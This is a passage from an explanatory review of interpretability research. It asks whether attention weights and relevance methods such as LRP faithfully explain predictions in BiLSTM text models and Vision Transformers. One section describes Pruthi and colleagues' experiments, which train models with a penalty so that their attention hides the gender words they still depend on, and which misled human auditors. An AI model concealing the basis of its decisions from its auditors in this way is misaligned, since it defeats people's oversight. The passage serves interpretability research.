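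The zeros are weaker evidence about AttnLRP itself, because Nishankar and colleagues built the extension. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark with the same first author, treats AttnLRP as undefined on such models. *HiLRP* also warns that in timm, a widely used library of image models, a normalisation layer can bypass its rule without raising an error, and that this alone forces the sum to zero. Some of the failures may therefore come from the software, and a small correction might fix them.

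HiLRP's pixel scores add up to between 13% and 77% of the logit, although its abstract says it preserves conservation. Nishankar and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds for tokens but becomes approximate when the γ-rule carries relevance through the first layers to the pixels. They give the lower end as one sixth, but their table lists 0.13 for EfficientViT-B1, which is closer to one eighth. The pixel scores for that model therefore leave out 87% of the logit.

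*HiLRP* is a preprint that compares its own method with others, using measures it chose itself. It reports several unfavourable results. On a standard ViT-B, for example, AttnLRP's peak fell on the object in 78% of images and HiLRP's in 70%. It also acknowledges that the objects in its test images are large and central, which makes the peak test easy. The localisation results depend on γ for every model, and conservation also depends on γ for EfficientViT-B2.

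The claim that no earlier method offers a unified framework also needs qualification. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) had already presented a model-agnostic form of LRP, which works on the graph of operations that the software records while running a model and so doesn't depend on layer names. A direct comparison would show how much HiLRP's four categories add.

### Is conservation enough for faithfulness?

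Conservation constrains only the total of the patch scores. A heatmap that gives each of the 196 patches 1/196 of the logit conserves it but reveals nothing about the model, so believing that a method gives each patch the right share requires a separate reason.

The rescaling in Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method preserves the total relevance but can misstate what each part contributed. In the earlier example, a residual connection added 100 and −99. The formula divides the total relevance of 1 in proportion to their absolute sizes, so the two parts get 0.503 and 0.497. The part that lowered the output now appears to have raised it by almost as much as the other part.

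Experiments also suggest that better conservation doesn't always mean a more faithful heatmap. AttnLRP's softmax rule lost much more relevance than the constant-attention rule in the HiLRP ablation, yet it did slightly better in Achtibat and colleagues' removal test on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues also compared heatmaps with estimated Shapley values for image regions. On Swin-T, the rank correlations for HiLRP (0.528) and Grad-CAM (0.515) were within the margin of error, even though Grad-CAM doesn't conserve the logit at all.

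Even an exact division of the logit can disagree with ablation. In the earlier example, the model needs only one eye to recognise a face. If the eyes account for the whole logit of 8, ablating one patch at a time gives each eye a score of 0. Their Shapley values are 4 and 4, because each eye is added first in half of the possible orders. A conserving map can't give both eyes 0, since its scores have to add up to 8. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about disagreements between relevance scores and one-at-a-time ablation.

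## What did Jain and Wallace test, and what did they find?

The dispute over attention as an explanation began when Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and ablation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They examined a belief, stated or implied in many papers on text models, that the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for the output. They concluded that the usual attention layers don't meaningfully explain predictions, and that nobody should treat their weights as explanations.

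Jain and Wallace mainly tested a BiLSTM, a recurrent network for text, with a single attention layer on top. Their experiments included no transformers, and so no Vision Transformers.

### The models and the two requirements

An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, after each word. A BiLSTM runs two LSTMs, one from each end of the text, and joins their states. Each word therefore has a hidden state that can contain information from the entire text. The attention layer gives the hidden state h_t of word t a weight α_t, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum:

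$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here θ is a learned set of numbers and σ turns the resulting score into a probability. The attention weights come from a softmax, as in a ViT, but no residual connection bypasses the attention layer.

Jain and Wallace used seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also used four question-answering datasets and one for inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average text length ranged from 8 to 2,188 words across the datasets. For comparison, they also trained models with a much simpler "averaging" encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

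Jain and Wallace argue that if attention explains predictions faithfully, the weights should correlate with other measures of how important each word is, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they regard the alternative weights as an equally plausible explanation of it.

### Attention compared with gradients and word removal

To test whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, Jain and Wallace computed two other scores for every word. The first is the absolute gradient of the output with respect to the word. They held the attention weights fixed in this calculation, so the gradient measures the word's effect at the weights shown in the heatmap.

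The other score, leave-one-out, is a form of ablation. Jain and Wallace delete the word, run the model again and measure the change in the output by the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and that of "negative" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the TVD is 0.2.

They then compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Without ties,

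$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose attention ranks four words as "waste", "time", "movie", "the", and gradients rank them as "waste", "movie", "the", "time". Four of the six word pairs are in the same order in both rankings and two are not, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

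The table gives mean correlations for seven of the twelve datasets. A range means that the average differed between the classes.

| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
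| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all twelve datasets, the correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. A correlation of 0.47 means that about 74% of word pairs are in the same order under both measures, while 0.08 means 54%, compared with 50% by chance.

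Attention and gradients are better described as "weakly correlated" than as "frequently uncorrelated," the abstract's phrase. Every mean correlation was positive, and the correlation was statistically significant for nearly every film review and hospital record. Significant correlations were rarer in datasets of short texts, partly because a 19-word sentence has too few words to establish a weak correlation.

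### Why the encoder makes such a difference

Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the problem by mixing information across words. The model computes attention over hidden states, which any word in the text may have influenced, but the heatmap shows the weights over the original words. In "the film was not good", the hidden state at "film" could already contain the information that the review is negative. High attention to "film" would then reflect the effect of "not good". Tutek and Šnajder (2020) write in *Staying True to Your Word* that the weight belongs to the word in context, and that training a classifier does not reward the network for preserving the individual word in its hidden state.

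The formula for the gradient shows the same thing. With attention fixed, and leaving out a factor common to all words, the gradient for word t is

$$g_t \propto \Big|\sum_s \alpha_s\,\frac{\partial(\theta\cdot h_s)}{\partial x_t}\Big|$$

where x_t is the input for word t. In the averaging encoder, word t affects only its own hidden state, so the sum has a single term and the attention weight α_t directly multiplies the gradient. A fairly high correlation is therefore partly built in. In the BiLSTM, word t can affect every hidden state, and its own attention weight appears in only one term of the sum. A word with almost no attention can have a large gradient because other hidden states carry its content.

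So the averaging encoder is a useful control because it shows the test can detect agreement when words stay separate. It is weaker as independent evidence that attention explains simple models, because the gradient already contains the attention weight.

Hidden states can also be so alike that it hardly matters which of them get attention. If every h_t were the same vector h, the weighted sum would be h for any weights, since the weights add up to 1. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states of LSTMs are. They averaged the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean hidden state, which gives 1 if all states point in the same direction. The average was between 0.43 and 0.77 on their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions.

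They then trained LSTMs with an extra penalty for similar hidden states. On IMDB, the similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights changed these models' outputs substantially, whereas it had made little difference to the ordinary LSTM on several datasets. The attention weights also agreed better with gradients on most tasks, though not on SNLI. These results are stronger evidence for the role of the encoder than the comparison with averaging, because Mohankumar and colleagues kept the recurrent design and changed how it was trained.

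*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied the same tests to more medical texts. Attention weights again correlated modestly with gradients for the BiLSTM and more strongly for the simple encoder.

### Is rank correlation a fair test?

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including the many pairs in which neither word matters. Records in the diabetes dataset average 1,858 words. If attention and gradients agreed exactly on the five most important words in a record of that length and ordered the rest at random, τ would be about 0.005 on average, because only about 0.5% of the pairs include one of those five words. A reader could still use the heatmap to find the decisive words, even though the correlation would be practically zero.

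Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to τ and so lower it artificially, but they give two reasons why noise can't fully explain the low values. First, noise should also affect gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet these correlated with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Second, the averaging encoder, tested on the same texts, had much higher correlations between attention and leave-one-out scores.

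These results show that attention ranks words differently from the other two measures, but not whether the measures disagree about the important words or the many unimportant ones. Jain and Wallace grant that all three might agree strongly on just the top few words.

Mohankumar and colleagues call τ misleading for this reason and use the Pearson correlation instead, which depends on the sizes of the scores and so gives more influence to words with large ones. For an ordinary LSTM, they found a mean correlation between attention and gradients of 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.80 on IMDB, far above the τ values of 0.08–0.13 and 0.37. The figures are not directly comparable, because their encoder read the text in one direction only. Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness, since one word with a high score on both measures can dominate it. Even with this measure, the correlation on bAbI 2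 was only 0.16.

A separate objection is that nobody knows which measure is right. Jain and Wallace say that they don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Leave-one-out, for example, can miss redundant words such as "awful" and "terrible" in one review, just as ablation missed the two eyes in a face.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) goes further and rejects rank correlation with other attribution methods as a test of attention. It reports that, for a transformer, those methods hardly correlate even with one another, so it makes little sense to demand that attention correlate with them. *Order in the Court* (2021) calls the approach "agreement as evaluation" and lists Abnar and Zuidema's tests of attention flow as an example. The objection is weaker against the original BiLSTM experiments, where gradients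 and leave-one-out scores did largely agree, than against a repeat of the test on a transformer.

### Shuffling the weights

The other requirement was that different weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace first tested this by randomly shuffling the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times, while keeping the hidden states fixed. They recorded the median TVD between the original output and the outputs after shuffling.

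Shuffling nearly uniform attention weights barely changes them, so the output should change little too. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change in output against the largest attention weight in each text. In many texts, the largest weight was high but the median change was small. A heatmap of such a text would suggest that a few words produced the prediction, although assigning their weights to random other words barely affected it.

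Their main example is a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention map highlighted "waste". Shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. The correlation between attention and gradients for this review was 0.29.

When the model is confident, though, a small change in probability can correspond to a much larger change in the logit. An increase from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the logit by 0.70, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.51 raises it by 0.04. The prediction for the review is stable, since 0.016 is still clearly negative, but part of that stability comes from measuring the change after σ has compressed it.

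### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffling might miss weights that are both very different and equally good at producing the output. Jain and Wallace therefore searched for them directly. For each text they looked for k alternative sets of weights, as far as possible from the original weights α̂ and from each other:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big)$$

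$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y^{(i)},\hat y\big)\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the output has many more possible values. The search penalised changes above ε instead of forbidding them, so Jain and Wallace discarded any result that exceeded the limit.

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are. With m as the average of the two sets,

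$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{m_t}+\frac12\sum_t q_t\log\frac{q_t}{m_t}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and has a maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when no word has nonzero weight in both. Changing the weights of three words from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0.9) gives a divergence of 0.62.

For each text, Jain and Wallace reported the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance. For many texts it was close to 0.69. It tended to be somewhat smaller when the original attention was concentrated on one word, but the trend was weak. For the film review, they found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and still give an output of 0.01.

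The model's formula explains why such weights are often available. In a classifier with two classes, the logit is a weighted average of one score per word:

$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t s_t,\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

Any attention weights that give the same average score give exactly the same prediction. If the hidden states at "waste" and "was" both have a score of −4.6, moving all the attention from one to the other doesn't change the prediction. In a BiLSTM the two states may well have similar scores, because the state at "was" can contain information from "waste" later in the text.

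The diabetes records are the main exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output substantially, and the search found only alternative weights close to the original ones. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same output. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction drops if those words receive less attention.

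Suppose, as an invented example, that one word naming the disease has a score of 5 and every other word has a score of −1. If that word gets 70% of the attention, the logit is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2. If the other words get all the attention, the logit is −1, however the attention is divided among them. In a record without such a word, every score is about −1, so any weights give about the same logit. This also suggests that heatmaps in general have no good way to show that a prediction rests on the absence of evidence.

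On the same dataset, the mean Kendall's τ between attention and gradients was lower for records with diabetes (0.38) than for those without (0.47), even though predictions depended more on attention for the records with diabetes. Each record has nearly two thousand words, so a few decisive words have little effect on τ.

Jain and Wallace note that the alternatives are harder to interpret because the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them. The search sets the weights directly instead of having the model compute them. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter make this separation from the model a central objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), which the next section discusses.

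The other complication is that a prediction may have several sufficient explanations. Jain and Wallace think a model should then highlight all of them, but accept that others may be satisfied with one. This is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they write that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output. If the hidden states for the two words contain the same evidence, either could be enough to explain the output. The heatmap would still mislead a reader who thinks the highlight on "was" refers to the word alone.

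### How far the results support the title

For a BiLSTM with one attention layer, the experiments make a good case against reading the heatmap as a ranking of words by influence. The ranking often differs from the ones produced by gradients and leave-one-out, and many predictions would barely change under a very different heatmap. The kind of attention seems to matter little, since replacing additive attention with the scaled dot product used in transformers gave broadly similar results.

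The paper's title claims more than these results show. Attention agreed with gradients far better in the averaging encoder, which served as a control, than in the BiLSTM, and the diabetes predictions show that attention can matter greatly even in a BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace are more careful in the body of the paper, where they limit the doubt to "at least" recurrent models, call attention's value as an explanation questionable "especially when a complex encoder is used", and say that other forms of attention may lead to different conclusions. They tested only a handful of attention variants and no tasks that produce text, such as translation.

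## Does a second set of weights with the same prediction refute the first?

Jain and Wallace found that a model can often make nearly the same prediction with very different attention weights, and they took this as evidence that the original weights don't explain the prediction. A few months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed this argument in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They did find Jain and Wallace's other experiments convincing, which showed that attention correlates only weakly with other measures of importance.

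### Two objections to swapping weights

One objection is that the model computes attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, separately for each text, so they didn't show that any model would produce them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, add that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, since the model doesn't output them.

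The other objection is that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and the model gives all its attention to "awful". It might have made the same prediction by attending to "terrible" instead. The alternative weights show that the prediction didn't need "awful", but they don't refute the claim that the model used it.

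The objection about trained parts is weaker if we only want to know whether the output depends on which hidden states get the attention. Setting the weights by hand tests that directly, much as ablation does. But it can't show whether a trained model could attend to other words and still make the same prediction.

### Why alternatives are easy to find

With two classes, as explained earlier, the attention weights affect the prediction only through the logit Σ α_t s_t, the weighted average of the words' scores. A change δ in the weights therefore leaves the prediction unchanged if

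$$\sum_t \delta_t = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \delta_t s_t = 0$$

The first equation keeps the total attention at 1, and the second keeps the logit fixed. With T words, two equations leave T − 2 independent directions of change, or T − 1 if all the scores are equal. The average IMDB review has 179 words, which leaves 177 directions.

If three words have scores of −4, −2 and 0, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give a logit of −2, although the middle word gets the most attention in the first set and none in the second. With T words and K classes, the output depends on K − 1 numbers, which leaves T − K directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The weights therefore have less freedom when there are more possible answers, and Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the questions about CNN articles, the most open-ended task, were hard to manipulate by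 shuffling the weights.

We can't tell from the number of free directions how far the weights can move, because no weight can be negative. In the invented diabetes record from the previous section, one word had a score of 5, all others had −1, and the logit was 3.2. Only a weight of 0.7 on the decisive word gives that logit. A record of 1,858 words still has 1,856 free directions, but moving along them only redistributes the remaining 30% of the attention. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of weights that give this logit therefore can't exceed 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21, compared with a general maximum of 0.69.

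### Is attention necessary and stable?

In the slides for *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation. Attention should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful to a model that sees each word without its context. They ran four tests on BiLSTM classifiers and measured performance by F1. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

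To test whether the models needed attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained versions with all attention weights fixed at the same value. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. On AG News, where the model separates world news from business news, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They excluded AG News and 20 Newsgroups because, they argued, attention can't explain a model's predictions if the model doesn't need it.

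Excluding 20 Newsgroups matters because it had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations between attention and gradients. But the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case, although uniform weights reduced performance by 0.009 there, practically the same as the 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups. A model trained with uniform weights can also learn to do without attention, so its performance doesn't prove that the original model didn't use its learned weights.

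Attention weights can also vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared their attention with the original model's. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but differed widely for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

If equally good models highlight different words in the same record, a doctor also can't assume that one model's heatmap shows the evidence any good model would use. A defender of attention could reply that the models work differently and that each heatmap is faithful to its own model.

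### A model trained to attend elsewhere

For the fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, a, to imitate the predictions of an ordinary model, b, while attending to different words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Training minimises this sum over all texts. TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL is another measure of how much two sets of attention weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training favours a larger difference between those sets. This adversary is far more constrained than a separate search for each text, because one set of learned parameters must produce the attention weights for every text.

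The table gives the best F1 among adversaries with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.4, and the results of a stronger push with λ = 0.001.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, F1 | Best adversary, F1 | Its divergence | Stronger push, F1 | Its divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.41 | 0.690 | 0.65 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.48 | 0.938 | 0.58 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.51 | 0.815 | 0.62 |
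| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.41 | 0.905 | 0.62 |

Trained models can attend to quite different words and perform about equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention. They also show that Jain and Wallace's search made the weights look considerably easier to change than they are. In one IMDB example, that search moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its attention over several words. For patients with diabetes, changing the attention soon affected the predictions, which fits the exception Jain and Wallace found.

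### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

The remaining test checks whether the weights contain useful information about individual words. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combined its outputs using attention weights taken from another model. The table shows the F1 scores, using the adversary with λ = 0.001.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
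|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights worked better than the ones the simple network learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did much worse on three datasets, and on both sets of film reviews they did even worse than uniform weights.

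The comparison is clearest on IMDB because the adversary classified as well as the ordinary model there. On Diabetes, the adversary's F1 had already dropped to 0.690. Anaemia is the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the large share of positive cases and the small number of informative words in such records. The adversary's attention had also changed less on that dataset.

However, this test measures whether the highlighted words help a different model. In the adversary, the BiLSTM may have moved the content of "awful" into the hidden state at "the", where attention reads it. The simple network has no BiLSTM, so a high weight on "the" doesn't help it, even though the adversary did read from that position. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that the adversary's weights misdescribe the adversary.

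### Erasing the attended parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked whether attention at least ranks the hidden states correctly, leaving aside how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of hidden states would shrink to sizes the output layer had never received in training.

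Their main model combines words into sentence vectors and then applies attention to the sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. This usually had more effect than erasing a random sentence, but often not much more, even when the two sentences' attention weights differed greatly.

One likely reason is that inputs repeat information, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore also erased hidden states one after another, from the highest-ranked down, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, which takes the content of the hidden state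 into account.

For 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention in over half of the texts. For all 16, it needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and far fewer erasures were enough. This suggests that recurrent encoders spread the same evidence over many hidden states. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance that people can't safely rely on.

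The objection about trained parts applies here too, because the model would not have produced the modified weights. But it doesn't explain why ranking by gradients gave smaller decisive sets than ranking by attention, since both rankings went through the same procedure.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi and colleagues avoid that objection by training models that produce misleading weights themselves. They chose words that the model needs, such as "she" and "Mr." in biographies, and added a penalty to the training loss:

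$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Big)$$

Here I is the set of chosen words. The penalty is 0 if these words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 1. The table compares ordinary training with training at λ = 1. The first column of figures gives the accuracy of a model trained on texts without the chosen words.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary | Attention on the words, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on the words, with penalty |
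|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of the person, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | below 0.000001% |
| Physician or surgeon, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | below 0.01% |
| Film review with an unrelated sentence added, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 61.0% | 0.07% |

In the first two rows, the model still uses the words but almost no attention falls on them. The film reviews are an exception because accuracy dropped considerably. But BERT, a larger transformer model, kept about 90% accuracy on the same reviews after training with the penalty.

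Pruthi and colleagues also found how the models do this. When they set the attention on gender words to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of cases correctly, because its recurrent connections had already copied the information to neighbouring hidden states. The accuracy of a model without an encoder fell to about 50%. That model had made the vectors of those words longer, which offsets a small attention weight just as patch B's long value vector did in the toy example.

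The heatmaps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at predictions of whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. When they saw the ordinary attention weights, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they judged that it had influenced none, although that model used gender too. Only three people took part, but the result shows the danger of auditing a model by its attention weights when its developer has a reason to hide something.

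These experiments show that a working model can give hardly any attention to words it depends on, but not how often this happens without the penalty. They also show that attention can be necessary and still easy to manipulate. In English-to-German translation, uniform weights lowered the quality score (BLEU) from 24.4 to 18.5. A manipulated model scored 23.7, although its attention on the matching source words had fallen from 20.6% to 7.0%.

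### Measuring the information in attended states

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) grouped hidden states by attention rank, so that one group held the most attended state of every text, the next held the second most attended, and so on. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the states and the model's output, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the output.

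The two rankings agreed closely for a BiLSTM with additive attention, the type Jain and Wallace mainly used, with an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.92. For dot-product attention, the average correlation over all encoders was 0.45. The correlation fell by at most 0.09 when Wen and colleagues repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training.

They take this as a sign that attention is robust. It also supports Jain and Wallace's point about alternatives, since two quite different sets of weights can both give more weight to informative states. It doesn't conflict with Serrano and Smith's results, because erasing a hidden state that contains a lot of information about the output may change nothing if other states contain the same information. The measure averages over many texts, so it can't be used to confirm the heatmap of a single text. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that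 it doesn't extend from hidden states to the original words.

### Is attention the right tool, or the right kind of cause?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should use attention to explain predictions at all. The goal in most papers in the debate is to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied reader is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Attribution methods based on gradients, relevance propagation or erasing words address that goal directly. Most of them follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention captures only one step of it. Gradients need just one additional backward pass, so convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention.

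This is a strong argument for that goal, but it doesn't show that any attribution method is correct. Bastings and Filippova point out that erasing a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and that some attribution methods have proved unreliable. They also consider attention's role inside a model worth studying, and accept that highlighted words can help people finish a task faster.

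Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, use philosophy of science to argue more broadly that attention can never explain a prediction causally. On the theory they apply, a causal explanation requires a "surgical" intervention, which changes one variable while the other relevant variables stay fixed. They agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that attention can't be separated from the layers that produce it, but they infer from this that no experiment on attention can be surgical. They recommend looking for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones.

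The inference is doubtful. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed while they changed the weights, but an intervention normally overrides whatever would otherwise set a variable. A narrower version of the argument holds for single weights, because softmax weights sum to one and so one of them can't change alone.

### Facts and definitions

"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" seem to contradict each other largely because "explanation" has more than one meaning. Jain and Wallace use it to mean a measure of how responsible each word is for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that, under this strict definition, several very different sets of weights for one prediction would be a problem, so they built a fairer test of whether such sets exist. If an explanation only has to be a plausible account, several can coexist, and researchers would have to ask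 people to judge how plausible each one is.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, warn against giving one answer for all models. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from the conflicting tests that attention offers no guarantees across tasks.

The factual disagreement is about how far a trained model's attention can change before its predictions suffer, and how often ordinary training produces attention that misses what the model uses. The amount attention can change ranges from hardly at all on data from patients with diabetes to almost freely on SST. Serrano and Smith's erasures suggest that attention often misses what the model uses in models with recurrent encoders.

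## Does the argument hold for Vision Transformers?

Jain and Wallace tested text models in which a single attention layer fed into the classifier. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads in twelve layers, with residual connections and feed-forward steps between them. Some of these differences make an attention map a worse explanation than it was for text, but others remove a problem that recurrent text models had.

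| Difference from the recurrent models | Consequence | Case against attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Many layers and heads | One map shows a small part of what the model read | Stronger |
| Patches exchange information through attention | The weights of earlier layers record the routes, which an LSTM hides in its hidden states | Weaker, for maps that combine layers |
| Residual connections around attention | The class token can carry the answer past the last layer's attention | Stronger |
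| Residual connections in the patch tokens | Each token keeps more of its own patch's content | Weaker |
| Feed-forward steps | They change a token's content without affecting the weights that delivered it | Stronger |

No attention map can show how a BiLSTM's recurrent connections moved information between words. In a ViT, however, attention is the only step that moves information between patches, as Murphy stresses in *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026). The full set of attention weights therefore shows every route information could have taken between patches, but not how much information moved along each one.

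Feed-forward layers do not move information between image patches, but they matter a great deal to the result. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, trained new copies of DeiT-S on ImageNet. Accuracy was 66.0% with random starting values, 71.7% when the copy started with a trained model's attention parameters, and 77.7% when it started with that model's feed-forward parameters.

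### A weight is only half of a contribution

In the toy example at the start, a patch with a low attention weight added more to the output than a patch with a high one, because its value vector was longer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, built a method on this point. They write what a head adds to token i as a sum over all tokens j:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

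A token's contribution is its attention weight α times its transformed value f(x), which is the token's value vector mapped back to full width. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of that product, ‖αf(x)‖, and call this norm-based analysis.

We also need the direction of the vector to explain a class score. Suppose a head in the last layer attends to three patches, and we know how much the class score would change per unit of attention to each.

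| Patch | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |

Patch C adds the most to the class score, although it gets the least attention. A and B get 90% of the attention between them, but their contributions cancel. The attention map would show A as six times brighter than C, and it would not show that B lowers the score. Vector lengths would not show this either. A long vector can raise the score, lower it or point in a direction that the classifier ignores, so a norm-based heatmap is still class-agnostic.

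The measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues come from text models. In BERT, they found that attention weights were misleading mainly for a few kinds of token. The separator that marks the end of a passage received a lot of attention but contributed little, because its transformed value vector tended to be shorter when its weight was higher (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). Vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, so a word with three times the weight of another would usually contribute more. But in the head with the most variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

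The formula is the same for a ViT, but these numbers may differ. Images contain no separators or full stops, though in some ViTs a few patches of plain background receive similarly heavy attention (see the next section).

### More weights than outputs

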